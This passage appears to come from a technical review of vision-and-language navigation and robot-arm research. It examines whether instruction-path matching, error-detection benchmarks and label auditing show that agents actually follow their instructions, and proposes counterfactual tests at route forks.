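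Zhao and colleagues also trained the 2019 alignment design on their negatives. Its AUC was between 72.9 and 89.4 on the six kinds of synthetic negatives but only 52.3 on real instructions, which is barely better than guessing. A high AUC on synthetic errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect errors in real instructions.

The labels are also less clear-cut than they look, because a "wrong" instruction often leaves a person enough information to reach the goal. People reached the goal in 75.1% of attempts with the unaltered instructions, 58.9% with the directions swapped, and 51.3% with the objects swapped.

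In *Fine-Grained Alignment in Vision-and-Language Navigation through Bayesian Optimization*, Song, Gianni and colleagues (2024) made the path negatives subtler by replacing only a few images. A search procedure chose the images whose replacement would most increase the matcher's loss. Replacing a few images moved the initial encoder's vector for a path by only 4.7 on average, compared with 74.8 for shuffling the path. After their training, the figures were 7.6 and 43.3. When used to choose among candidate paths in unfamiliar buildings, the new matcher succeeded 67.7% of the time, up from 66.7%.

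Song and colleagues' replacement images worked better when they came from a different room than from the same one. They suggest that same-room images were too similar to the originals to be informative. But an image from a different room is also easier to spot without reading the instruction, so the images that are more useful for training may make an easier test.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead refined the correct pairs. In *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations*, they generated about 535,000 instructions, matching each part to its own stretch of path and individual words to the landmarks they name. Adding the part-by-part pairs to one existing method raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 67.0% to 68.0%. Adding the word-landmark pairs to another left success at 71.1% on the unfamiliar validation buildings and raised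 it from 67.4% to 68.3% on the test set.

*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) generates an instruction for a path the agent has already walked, then gives the pair more weight in training the better the two align. Half of the alignment score compares landmark nouns with individual images, and this half would not detect a "left" that should have been "right". *BIT-Nav* (2026) trains vectors that represent the agent's movement history, making them more similar for histories that share an intent and endpoints. The emphasis on endpoints is reasonable for summarising movement, but it would be a poor way to check the middle of a route.

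All of these methods use matching to improve the navigator or the training data, whereas *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) aims to find errors in the instructions.

### What matching does for navigation

Huang and colleagues copied their encoders into two agents. One was Speaker-Follower. The other was Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (RCM), which learns first from demonstrations and then from a reward for getting closer to the goal. These are RCM's success rates, in per cent:

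| Encoders first trained on | Familiar buildings | Unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 55.3 | 41.1 |
| Alignment | 51.8 | 44.8 |
| Next scene | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Both | 55.8 | 46.1 |

Alignment raised the score by 3.7 points in unfamiliar buildings and lowered it by 3.5 points in familiar ones. The gain is about two and a half standard errors, given the 2,349 instructions tested. The loss is about one and a half, on 1,020 instructions, so it could be chance. Speaker-Follower showed the same pattern, though. Its score rose from 36.0% to 39.1% in unfamiliar buildings and fell from 51.9% to 50.2% in familiar ones.

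A third agent, AuxRN, shows the same pattern. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks*, training matching and navigation at the same time on a shared encoder. Matching alone raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 46.4% to 48.0% and lowered it in familiar ones from 58.6% to 56.5%. Perhaps matching discourages agents from memorising particular buildings. That would be welcome, but an agent can rely less on what it has memorised without relying more on its instruction.

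AuxRN's version of the task has a loophole as well. At each step the agent pays attention to some of the instruction's words, and the result is a weighted average of their vectors, *w*:

f = sum over words i of αᵢ × wᵢ

The agent's observations affect only the weights, α. The matching output receives *f* and a summary of an instruction. Half the time the instruction is the agent's own, and half the time it comes from another episode. The output is trained to detect when the instruction has been swapped. But *f* consists of word vectors from the agent's own instruction, so the output can do this by detecting whether the two pieces of text have the same source, without checking the path.

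In two example runs, this output rises as the agent walks and reaches almost 1 at the goal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent is precisely estimating whether the path and instruction agree. They also observe that in the last few steps the agent attends to the first and last words, whose vectors carry information about the whole sentence. Comparing text with text would be easiest in those steps, so the two runs are equally consistent with the agent using the loophole.

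Other training tasks bring similar gains without any matching. In AuxRN, learning to predict the angle of the next turn raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings to 47.9%, about the same as matching did. *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared paths with other paths and instructions with other instructions. Two paths with the same start and end count as similar if the longer one takes at most 1.2 times as many steps as the shortest route, and as different if it takes at least 1.4 times as many. Paraphrases of an instruction count as similar, and versions with parts shuffled or repeated count as different. A further loss treats neighbouring parts of one instruction as similar.

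None of these losses measures whether an instruction matches a path, but together they raised the success rate in unfamiliar R2R buildings from 57.2% to 62.1%. Much of the gain came from discarding negatives that were too easy or so similar to the original that they probably weren't negatives.

Liang and colleagues also tested on R4R. Success in unfamiliar buildings rose from 41.2% to 44.4%, while CLS stayed at 39.6, so the agent reached the goal more often without covering the described route any better.

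Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) report the most awkward result for matching in *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* They pretrained HAMT, an agent whose several pretraining tasks include matching, on instructions randomly assigned to the wrong paths, then fine-tuned it on correct pairs as usual.

| HAMT's pretraining | Matching accuracy after pretraining | Navigation success after fine-tuning |
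|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 96.4 | 57.8 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 94.9 | 58.1 |
| Instructions assigned to random paths | 36.2 | 51.8 |
| No pretraining | – | 45.8 |

Pretraining on random pairs left the agent unable to match instructions with paths, and it scored about the same as a version pretrained with blank instructions (36.5). Random pairs still produced 6 of the 12 points that pretraining added to navigation performance. The other 6 points required instructions that belonged to their paths, but they may not all have come from learning to match, because other pretraining tasks, such as predicting the next action, also required correct pairs.

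In the row with shuffled words, an instruction like "turn left wall of in when front brick" was almost as good for matching as the original. Knowing which objects appear, and in roughly what order, seems to be enough to match most R2R pairs. On RxR, which has longer routes and instructions, the same shuffling lowered navigation success by 4.7 points, so these findings partly reflect how easy R2R is.

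### A perfect matcher that ignores its instruction

Even a flawless matcher would leave open whether the agent follows its instructions. Consider an agent whose encoder produces features in two parts, *m* and *g*:

encoder(v, ℓ) = [ m(v, ℓ), g(v) ]

The part *m* combines what the agent has seen, *v*, with the instruction, *ℓ*, while the part *g* contains only what the agent has seen. The matching output uses *m* and is always right. The action output uses only *g*, so its policy is p(a | v), which does not depend on the instruction.

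In the kitchen from the earlier example, one door leads to the hall and another to the dining room. If the training routes always took the dining-room door, this agent takes that door whatever the instruction. When told to go through the hall, it still walks into the dining room. Its matching output correctly marks the path as not fitting the instruction, but that output does not affect its actions. The instruction has no influence on what the agent does, even though matching accuracy is perfect and the encoder is shared.

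Defenders of auxiliary tasks can reply that training is unlikely to produce such a neat division, because the two outputs share an encoder of limited size and both benefit from features that relate words to places. The two tasks overlap especially closely in RCM, where the action output receives a summary of the words that best fit the path so far. RCM finds those words by comparing path vectors with word vectors, much as the alignment matrix does. If matching has already made those comparisons informative, using them is the easiest way to reduce the navigation loss.

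The training data partly supports this reply. When demonstrations leave the same spot in different directions under different instructions, a policy that uses only *g* has a training loss that is higher by I(a; ℓ | v). R2R has enough such cases that agents do much worse without instructions, so training on it would rule out the extreme version of the counterexample.

A milder version could occur if *g* also contained the place where the instruction says to stop. An RCM agent that had learned a building's layout could read the destination, take the shortest path there and get full marks on R2R. The matching output would still check every landmark along the way, even though the policy didn't use them.

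Copying only the language encoder, trained on both tasks, raised RCM's success in unfamiliar buildings from 41.1% to 43.9%. Copying only the image encoder raised it to 42.5%, and copying both raised it to 46.1%. Copying the encoders would have made no difference if the action output used nothing that matching had shaped, so the training affects how the agent chooses actions.

The results do not establish that the agent's actions depend on comparing the instruction with the path. Success would also rise if the agent had better features for doors and staircases, or if it were better at identifying which words name a destination. Angle prediction, contrasts between paths, and pretraining on mismatched pairs all helped without teaching the agent to match instructions with paths.

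A tester could tell the possibilities apart by changing the instruction at a fork and checking whether the matching output and the action change. In the two-part agent, only the matching output would change. Editing the features inside a trained network could then show where the two parts separate.

Designers can also build the matching into the choice of action instead of giving it a separate output. The agent in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) first gives less weight to the parts of the instruction that resemble the path so far, then scores each possible next move by how well it matches what remains. The ordinary navigation loss trains all of this, without labels for progress. This design makes it harder to end up with an agent whose matcher goes unused, because the matching block produces the scores for the moves. But the loss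 still rewards only the right move. If the training routes always left a room by the same door, the block can learn to favour that door by its appearance and give it a high "match" score under any instruction.

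## Detecting wrong instructions and mislabelled demonstrations

A mismatch between an instruction and a trajectory can have several causes. Suppose the directions say to leave the kitchen through the hall, but the path goes through the dining room. The person giving directions may have misremembered the building, the agent may have ignored correct directions, or, if the path is a training recording, someone may have attached the wrong instruction to it. The pair looks the same in all these cases, so a method that locates the error has to assume that some part of the pair is right.

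### Wrong words in route directions

Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes by the person giving directions in *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Their benchmark, R2RIE-CE, takes R2R-CE instructions for unfamiliar buildings and changes words in them:

- **Direction errors** replace a word with its opposite, such as "left" for "right" or "into" for "out of".
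- **Object errors** name a different object that often stands in the same room, such as a sofa for a chair.
- **Room errors** name a different room that is often next door, such as a bathroom for a bedroom.

Two further sets combine errors. One has a room error and an object error in each altered instruction, and the other has all three types of error. Each set also includes the original of every altered instruction, so half of its instructions are wrong.

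The detector, IEDL, checks an instruction for errors by comparing its words with what an agent saw while following it. The agent is BEVBert, an existing navigation agent whose weights stay frozen, and it follows the instruction whether or not the instruction is correct. IEDL represents each word, and the panorama at each stop, as a vector. A four-layer transformer relates the stops to the words and collects the result in one summary vector. Two outputs computed from this vector estimate whether the instruction contains an error and which word is wrong.

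The table compares how much each error lowers BEVBert's success rate with IEDL's AUC for that error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rates, in per cent, come from *I2EDL* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team. It reports BEVBert's success rate on each set with half the instructions altered, and again with all the original instructions restored, which is enough to calculate its success rate on the altered half.

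| Error | Success, correct text | Success, altered text | IEDL's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 58.5 | 48.3 | 0.58 |
| Object | 58.7 | 53.5 | 0.74 |
| Room | 60.4 | 55.8 | 0.80 |
| Room and object | 61.1 | 53.5 | 0.91 |
| All three | 61.9 | 42.9 | 0.94 |

The original paper's formula defines the drop in success as a difference in percentage points, but the text describes the same figures as relative decreases. The paper reports a 30.64% drop for all three errors together. Its table shows a drop of 19 points, which is 31% of 61.9, so the published figures are relative.

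The AUC of 0.94 is probably a little too high, because Taioli and colleagues measured it on the same set they used to choose which version of IEDL to keep.

### Why wrong turns are hard to detect

Of the single errors, a wrong direction does the most harm and is the hardest to detect, perhaps for the same reason. IEDL compares the instruction with the route the agent took while following it. If the instruction wrongly says "left" and the agent obeys, the text and path agree at that point. The only evidence of a mistake comes later, when the landmarks fail to appear. A wrong room name is less likely to change the route, so the agent may well walk into the bedroom while the text says "bathroom".

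Zhao and colleagues' 2021 matcher detected swapped directions much better than IEDL, but it compared the altered text with the unchanged original route. The unchanged route may not explain the whole difference, because the matcher also received the angle of every move, which must help with words like "left".

IEDL's scores are therefore a poor measure of how well BEVBert follows instructions. An agent that ignored room names would make room errors easier to detect, since its route would never change to match the wrong name. The drop in success is more informative because it shows that direction words affect where BEVBert ends up, but it doesn't show whether BEVBert carried out the altered instruction or just got lost.

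People seem to rely on the words differently from BEVBert. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, swapping objects hurt people's performance more than swapping directions did, whereas the reverse was true for BEVBert. People may work out that a direction such as "left" is wrong when they notice that a landmark is missing. The contrast is only suggestive, however, because the two studies swapped different numbers of words.

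IEDL would also make a poor test of the agent because its training labels mark only errors in the instructions. Even with correct instructions, BEVBert fails in about 40% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. When it strays, its path no longer matches the instruction, but the example is still labelled error-free because the instruction is correct. Training on such examples pushes IEDL to overlook the agent's mistakes.

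Some of the altered instructions also look wrong on their own. One example sends the agent into the bathroom to stop in front of the closet, near the bed. A reader or a trained detector could suspect that "bathroom" is wrong without seeing the building. Taioli and colleagues compared IEDL with a simple method that looks for each named room and object in the agent's images. That method scored 0.57 on room errors and 0.59 on object errors, well below IEDL. IEDL could be ahead because it uses the images better or because it spots odd sentences. Testing a detector trained on the text alone would show which.

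### Using the flags

Taioli and colleagues also ran IEDL on unaltered data. On the 1,839 R2R-CE episodes in unfamiliar buildings, it flagged 25 with a score above 0.99, and a manual check found real errors in 8 of them. They also applied it, without retraining, to the longer instructions of RxR-CE, using a different navigation agent. IEDL flagged 118 of 3,669 episodes, and 10 of those had real problems, including wrong goal positions and faults in the 3D model.

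About one flag in three was right on the first dataset and one in twelve on the second. The flags are still useful for cleaning a benchmark, since someone can check 143 episodes much faster than 5,508. The errors among the unflagged episodes have not been counted. The precision is much lower than the AUCs might suggest because half the instructions in R2RIE-CE are wrong, whereas real datasets contain few errors and many correct instructions that can be flagged by mistake. The same problem affects alarms on running robots.

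Detection during the trip would let the agent ask for help. In *I2EDL*, the agent starts checking after a few steps and asks a simulated user about the word it suspects. If the guess is within one word of the error, the user supplies the correct word. These are averages over the five error sets:

| Method | Success (%) | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 55.4 | 0 |
| Ask when IEDL detects an error | 56.1 | 0.90 |
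| Ask about a random word at every step | 56.4 | 3.70 |
| Correct text from the start | 60.1 | – |

IEDL spares the user many questions, but it recovers only 0.7 of the 4.7 points lost to the errors, and it recovers nothing on direction errors. Direction errors also need the earliest correction. When the team let the agent walk for a while before supplying the right instruction, success fell most for direction errors and for all three error types combined.

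In *IMAC-AgriVLN*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object that IEDL needs images from the whole trip, while an agent about to set off has only one. They built a benchmark for farm robots by changing an adjective, a noun or a verb in each instruction. In their method, a general vision-language model checks the instruction against the current camera image, at the start and at every step, and rewrites any word it classifies as wrong.

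The model identified 57% of the wrong nouns but only 15% of the wrong verbs and 9% of the wrong adjectives. The scoring is lenient, because the model succeeds if it names the wrong word at any point in the episode, no matter how many correct words it also flags. Navigation success rose from 10% to 14% with mistaken instructions and fell from 23% to 21% with correct ones.

Like IEDL, this check is better at detecting errors about objects than errors about movements. An image can show whether a signboard is present, but a single image contains no evidence about whether "rotate" should have been "move".

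In one failed episode, the instruction mentioned a person standing outside the camera's view. The model saw only a cornfield and changed "person" to "cornfield", and the robot stopped almost at once. An agent has to search for something before concluding that it is missing.

### When the named object is missing

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that search part of the task. It started from REVERIE, a navigation dataset whose instructions name an object in a particular room. For each instruction, a language model substituted a plausible object that the room does not contain. "Turn off the exhaust fan" in the laundry room became "sit on the stool". An object detector then searched every panorama of the room for the new object, and if the detector found one, the pipeline tried another substitute. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%.

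The agent must go to the room, look around and either identify the object or report that it is not there. The instruction is deliberately wrong in half the episodes, and the agent is judged on its final report. The correct and incorrect versions of each instruction share the same starting point and room, so an agent that always gives the same answer can be right only half the time.

Their main score, REV-SPL, is zero unless the agent reaches the room and reports correctly. Otherwise it is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, *C*, multiplied by a penalty for exploring either more or less than a reference path:

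score = C × min(p, r) / max(p, r)

Here *p* is the length of the agent's exploration and *r* is the length of the reference. An agent loses most of the score if it guesses after a quick glance or wanders for too long.

The table gives results in unfamiliar buildings as percentages. DUET is a trained navigation agent, and the next three agents rely on general-purpose language or vision-language models. ROAM, Su and colleagues' method, uses DUET to reach the room and a language model to search it. The third column of figures is the second divided by the first.

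| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and reported correctly | Correct reports among those that reached it | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 63 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 66 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 47 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 56 | 1.5 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 66 | 5.6 |

Once they reach the right room, even the best agents report correctly only about two-thirds of the time, while always giving the same answer would be correct half the time. ROAM leads mostly because it reaches the right room more often. The language models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

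A correct report is also weak evidence about how the agent navigated. In ROAM, one component finds the room, and another searches it using an object detector that looks for the named object. The report therefore depends on the instruction by design, but the route could still rely on a proxy. A wrong report can also reflect a navigation failure. When ROAM said that an object was missing although it was there, it had failed to reach the right room 55.7% of the time.

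The two versions in each pair differ only in the object and sometimes the verb, so a tester could count how often an agent gets both right, which would be a stricter test than the averages in the table. A trained agent might still learn which objects the language model tends to substitute, and a baseline given only the instruction would reveal that.

Robot arms usually have no action for reporting that something is missing. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight VLAs impossible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. When the instruction named an absent object or destination, the arms completed the scene's original task in 64% of episodes on average, ranging from 32% for OpenVLA to 79% for OpenVLA-OFT.

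This looks like a scene shortcut, in which the policy does the scene's familiar task regardless of the instruction. But the instruction was impossible to follow, and a helpful person asked for something that isn't there might also pick up the nearest equivalent.

An arm that does not finish the original task may still have been attempting it, so failure is just as ambiguous. Hou and colleagues therefore examined failures by policies that had completed the same task under a valid instruction. On average, the gripper still moved 59% to 74% as far toward the original object as in the successful run, depending on the policy. Adding a request to check the instruction first did not reliably help. For one policy, π0-FAST, it reduced completion of the original task under impossible instructions by 21 points but also reduced success under valid instructions by 39 points.

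### Auditing the labels on demonstrations

Instructions can also be wrong in the training data. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that crowd-sourced robot recordings often have inaccurate or meaningless labels such as "Test run". To fix this, it uses a vision-language model to write new instructions from frames of each recording.

*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method for finding the wrong labels, called Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF). MMPF checks individual labels without using a robot policy. It assumes that each trajectory shows a competent demonstration and that most labels are correct.

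MMPF treats each sensor separately: the head camera, the wrist camera, and the robot's own record of its position and movement. An encoder turns a whole recording from one sensor into a vector. The method then estimates which task the recording shows:

1. It finds the 30 most similar recordings and adds up their labels, giving closer ones more weight. This gives each task *y* a share, N(y).
2. It averages all recordings with the same label into a class prototype. Each task gets a second share, P(y), which is larger the closer its prototype is to the recording.
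3. It combines the two as p(y) ∝ √(N(y) × P(y)), so a task needs support from both.
4. It gives the sensor a weight, r = 1 − H(p) / log(number of tasks), where H is entropy. A sensor that clearly favours one task gets a weight near one, and a sensor that cannot tell the tasks apart gets zero.
5. It raises each sensor's probabilities to the power of that sensor's weight and multiplies them together. This is called a product of experts.

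If the winning task differs from the label, MMPF flags the recording and proposes the winner as the correct label.

In this made-up example, a dataset has two tasks, the stove and the drawer. One recording is labelled "put the bowl on the stove", and something blocks the wrist camera. The table gives each sensor's support for "drawer".

| Sensor | Neighbours | Prototypes | Combined | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
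| Head camera | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Wrist camera | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Position and movement | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The product gives "drawer" a probability of 0.81, so MMPF flags the "stove" label.

MMPF treats labels as categories and checks whether a recording resembles others in its category, without processing the text of the instruction. If everyone who recorded the drawer task had labelled it "stove", each recording's neighbours would have the same wrong label, and MMPF would not detect the error.

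The method could itself rely on a proxy. Where each scene has one task, recordings of the same task look alike because of the scene, and MMPF could find wrong labels without using information about what the arm did. It might then flag a correctly labelled recording of an unusual task in a familiar scene, because its neighbours all have another label. Holk and colleagues would least want to delete these recordings, since they break the link between scene and task. Their experiments did not include this case.

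To test detection, they changed 30% of the labels in LIBERO and in two datasets from physical robots. In LIBERO, they chose recordings that resembled another task and gave them that task's label. In the physical-robot datasets, they changed labels at random. The table gives AUC as a percentage. Confident Learning flags labels that a trained classifier finds unlikely, Retrieval compares the recording with the instruction directly, and LEMoN uses neighbours among both recordings and instructions.

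| Dataset | MMPF | Confident Learning | Retrieval | LEMoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 99.2 | 77.7 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| LIBERO-Long | 99.0 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 93.6 |
| Physical: bottle and mug | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Physical: tabletop actions | 99.6 | 98.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 |

The LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so MMPF's score of 99.2 there must come from differences in what happened rather than from recognising the scene. In a second test on LIBERO, which corrupted labels in whole clusters of similar recordings, MMPF scored between 99.0 and 100.

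When MMPF correctly flagged a label in the physical data, its proposed replacement was right 97.9% of the time for the bottle and mug and 94.9% for the tabletop actions. Confident Learning's replacements were right 67.2% and 85.6% of the time.

The more elaborate parts of MMPF add little. On the bottle-and-mug data, a plain vote among neighbours across all sensors scored 89.3 on F1, which accounts for both false flags and missed errors, and the full method scored 91.8. It is also unclear how well these results carry over to naturally occurring mistakes, because even the physical datasets had artificial label errors. MMPF would also treat a label such as "Test run" as another task.

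### Training on the cleaned data

Holk and colleagues next trained policies on the corrupted data, with and without cleaning. In simulation, they deleted the flagged recordings and trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, three times for each method. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, MMPF raised success from 58.7% (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 66.7) to 77.5% (71.8 to 83.2). Retrieval reached 66.0% and Confident Learning 62.8%. On LIBERO-Spatial, the rise from 70.3% to 76.7% is well within the uncertainty, and on LIBERO-Long, success barely changed.

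They trained π0.5 for the physical robots. The tabletop tasks were to look at, drive to, pick up or place a mug or a piece of paper. They ran 80 trials for each policy.

| Treatment of flagged recordings | Tabletop success (%) | 95% interval | Placing only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 63.2 to 82.1 | 50 |
| Deleted, using MMPF | 78.8 | 68.6 to 86.3 | 40 |
| Relabelled, using MMPF | 90.0 | 81.5 to 94.8 | 65 |
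| Relabelled, using Confident Learning | 85.0 | 75.6 to 91.2 | 40 |

Relabelling helped more than deleting, probably because a mislabelled recording still shows a useful movement. Placing, which needs precise control, got worse when the robot had fewer examples to learn from. On the bottle-and-mug tasks, relabelling with MMPF raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%, but each policy had only 40 trials, so the intervals overlap widely.

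All these tests used ordinary instructions, so they do not show what the robots would do if the instruction and the scene pointed to different objects.

### The named object or the usual one

Holk and colleagues built CF-Object, following the design of Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF. For instance, in the LIBERO-Object scene where the arm always picked up the alphabet soup, the instruction is now to pick up the milk. The instruction is correct, and the test checks whether the policy follows it.

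The table gives success in per cent, with 95% intervals over the three training runs.

| Cleaning method | LIBERO-Object | CF-Object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 (75.6 to 96.7) | 15.0 (6.0 to 24.0) |
| LEMoN | 86.2 (84.3 to 88.1) | 24.5 (22.0 to 27.0) |
| Retrieval | 85.0 (67.6 to 100) | 29.5 (24.1 to 34.9) |
| Confident Learning | 85.8 (80.8 to 90.9) | 30.8 (28.1 to 33.5) |
| MMPF | 83.2 (78.6 to 87.8) | 30.9 (25.8 to 36.0) |

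Cleaning the labels showed no benefit on LIBERO-Object but doubled the success rate on CF-Object, where the intervals for MMPF and no cleaning do not overlap. Confident Learning did as well as MMPF and Retrieval did nearly as well, as expected on a suite where every method finds most of the wrong labels.

Holk and colleagues also recorded which object the arm grasped in CF-Object, again in per cent:

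| Cleaning method | Grasped the named object | Grasped the usual object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 40.3 |
| LEMoN | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| Retrieval | 41.2 | 18.2 |
| Confident Learning | 40.6 | 19.6 |
| MMPF | 41.4 | 14.3 |

MMPF reduced grasps of the usual object the most, though these figures come without uncertainty intervals. Those grasps fell by 26 points, but grasps of the named object rose by only 13. In at least 44% of episodes, the policy trained on MMPF's data grasped neither object. Cleaning the data therefore removed some wrong grasps without replacing them with correct ones.

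The corrupted labels explain much of the policy's original habit of ignoring the instruction. In LIBERO-Object the scene determines the task, so changing a label from "soup" to "milk" creates a recording in which the arm takes the soup although the instruction is to take the milk. CF-Object tests that same combination, and the uncleaned data had in effect demonstrated ignoring the instruction. A policy could match every recording by using only the scene, but only 70% by using only the instruction.

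Removing the wrong labels makes the instructions more reliable, but the policy can still ignore them when the scene alone predicts the task, as in the kitchen where every demonstration goes to the stove. MMPF found nearly all the wrong labels in this suite, so its 30.9% is probably close to what correct labels alone would achieve. Training on the original labels would test this. Raising the figure much further would require correctly labelled demonstrations of fetching the milk in the soup scene.

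## Giving navigation agents a different instruction at the same fork

CF-Object tests a robot arm by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for the other option. A tester can do the same with a navigation agent at a fork in a route. Earlier studies of navigation agents mostly changed individual words in existing instructions and measured the effect on success rate. They showed which kinds of words the agents needed, but the altered instructions seldom described another route the agent could take, which a test of instruction following requires.

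### Masking and swapping words

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) replaced words in the instructions with a mask symbol and measured how much the success of nine trained agents fell. They masked either the nouns or a set of direction words ("left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop"). They also masked the same number of words at random, because losing any word might do some harm. The table gives the percentage change in success from each agent's ordinary score. Touchdown is an outdoor dataset made from street photographs.

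| Agent and dataset | Nouns masked | As many random words | Direction words masked | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop, R2R | −36 | −31 | −23 | −11 |
| PREVALENT, R2R | −20 | −8 | −11 | −3 |
| HAMT, RxR | −32 | −23 | −28 | −9 |
| ARC, Touchdown | −36 | −55 | −90 | −23 |

The indoor agents used both nouns and direction words, although removing random words hurt EnvDrop's performance almost as much as removing nouns. ARC lost nearly all its performance without direction words. It did better without nouns than with random words removed, presumably because the random removals included some direction words.

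Zhu and colleagues masked words only during testing, so part of each drop may come from the unfamiliar input, as with the blank instructions given to π0. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) describes an experiment that masked words during both training and testing. The outdoor agent still performed well without direction words, apparently because it had learned to work out the turns from the rest of the text.

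Zhu and colleagues also masked objects in the images. HAMT lost 32% of its success when the nouns were removed from the instructions, but only 23% when the objects they named were masked. Masking the same number of random objects reduced its success by 20%. If HAMT had been matching the word "sofa" to the sofa in the image, masking the sofa should have reduced its success much more than masking a random object.

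Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, exchanged "left" and "right" throughout the R2R instructions. These are success rates in unfamiliar buildings, in per cent:

| Agent | How it chooses | Original text | Nouns masked | Left and right swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLN-BERT | Ranks whole paths | 55.9 | 43.7 | 56.1 |
| AirBert | Ranks whole paths | 66.5 | 49.9 | 66.0 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | Step by step | 62.8 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
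| PREVALENT | Step by step | 58.0 | 43.2 | 47.9 |

VLN-BERT and AirBert are matchers that choose among up to 30 candidate paths, and reversing every turn in the instructions made almost no difference to them. At 93% of the turns there was at least one other way to go, so a lack of alternatives does not explain this. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a matcher, because it sees each whole path at once, can pick the path with the right landmarks and disregard the turn words, which matter most at a fork.

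Training can partly correct this. Hahn and colleagues retrained VLN-BERT with shuffled paths as negative examples and extra practice at filling in masked spatial words. Its success rate rose to 60.6%, and swapping "left" and "right" now lowered it by 3.2 points.

Recurrent VLN-BERT's 16-point drop and BEVBert's drop on the direction errors in R2RIE-CE show that both agents use direction words, but not that they followed the new ones. Turning the other way may not be right either, because a swapped instruction often contradicts itself. If it sends the agent left to a piano that stands on the right, for instance, heading for the piano is a reasonable response.

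### Adding one command

Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, built episodes in which the correct next move is known. They cut RxR episodes short and appended a command, such as "turn right and walk forward". They then forced the agent along the recorded path to the cut and measured its probabilities for the next move. This avoids the problem that, when whole episodes are scored, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. For turns, they kept only places with at least one exit in the named direction and at least two elsewhere.

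A command to turn left raised HAMT's probability of moving left by 0.38, and a command to turn right raised its probability of moving right by 0.44. Commands to walk towards a named object had much less effect, raising the probability of moving in a direction within 15 degrees of it by 0.07. HAMT's errors on these commands resembled those of a simple agent that just prefers to go forward.

Comparing a command with no command is a little unfair, though, because an instruction that ends early implies that the agent has arrived. HAMT stopped about 65% of the time when Yang and colleagues added no command. Any command to move would shift probability away from stopping, and some of it would go to the correct direction by chance. Comparing "turn left" with "turn right" at the same spot avoids this problem.

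Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Navigating the Nuances*, using 192 commands of each kind, paired by starting view. Their dual success rate counts how often an agent obeys both commands in a pair. An agent that always turns right would obey half the commands but score zero on this measure. All the agents trained on R2R scored much lower on the dual measure than on single turns. Agents that used a general-purpose language model to choose their moves showed little bias toward either side.

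The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether better navigators obey commands better. Yang and colleagues found that skill scores tended to rise with success on full routes, but they compared only three agents, of which HAMT was the strongest. Wang and colleagues also tested later agents that build maps, and in their results the pattern does not hold. BEVBert completed more R2R routes in unfamiliar buildings than HAMT (75% against 63%) but obeyed fewer turning commands (63% against 80%).

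Wang and colleagues gave their commands at the start of an episode, before the agent had moved. In ordinary use, the agent receives the whole instruction at the start and has already carried out part of it by the time it reaches a fork.

### Recombining two routes

NavBind, by Sun and colleagues, tests agents in the middle of a journey. It uses pairs of routes from R2R-CE and RxR-CE through the same building that share a stretch and then separate at a fork. Existing annotations link each part of an instruction to the part of the path it describes, so Sun and colleagues could cut both instructions exactly at the fork and swap the endings.

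Suppose these are the two instructions, with a bar at the fork:

- **Route A:** "Leave the bedroom and walk down the hall. | Turn left into the kitchen."
- **Route B:** "Go past the painting and along the hall. | Go up the stairs and wait at the top."

The tester first takes the agent along route A from its start to the fork, so that its memory contains the images and actions from that part of the route. At the fork, the tester gives it A's complete instruction and records its response. The tester then repeats this from the same point with an instruction that joins A's beginning to B's ending: "Leave the bedroom and walk down the hall. Go up the stairs and wait at the top." Both instructions correctly describe the journey so far, and the agent can carry out either one.

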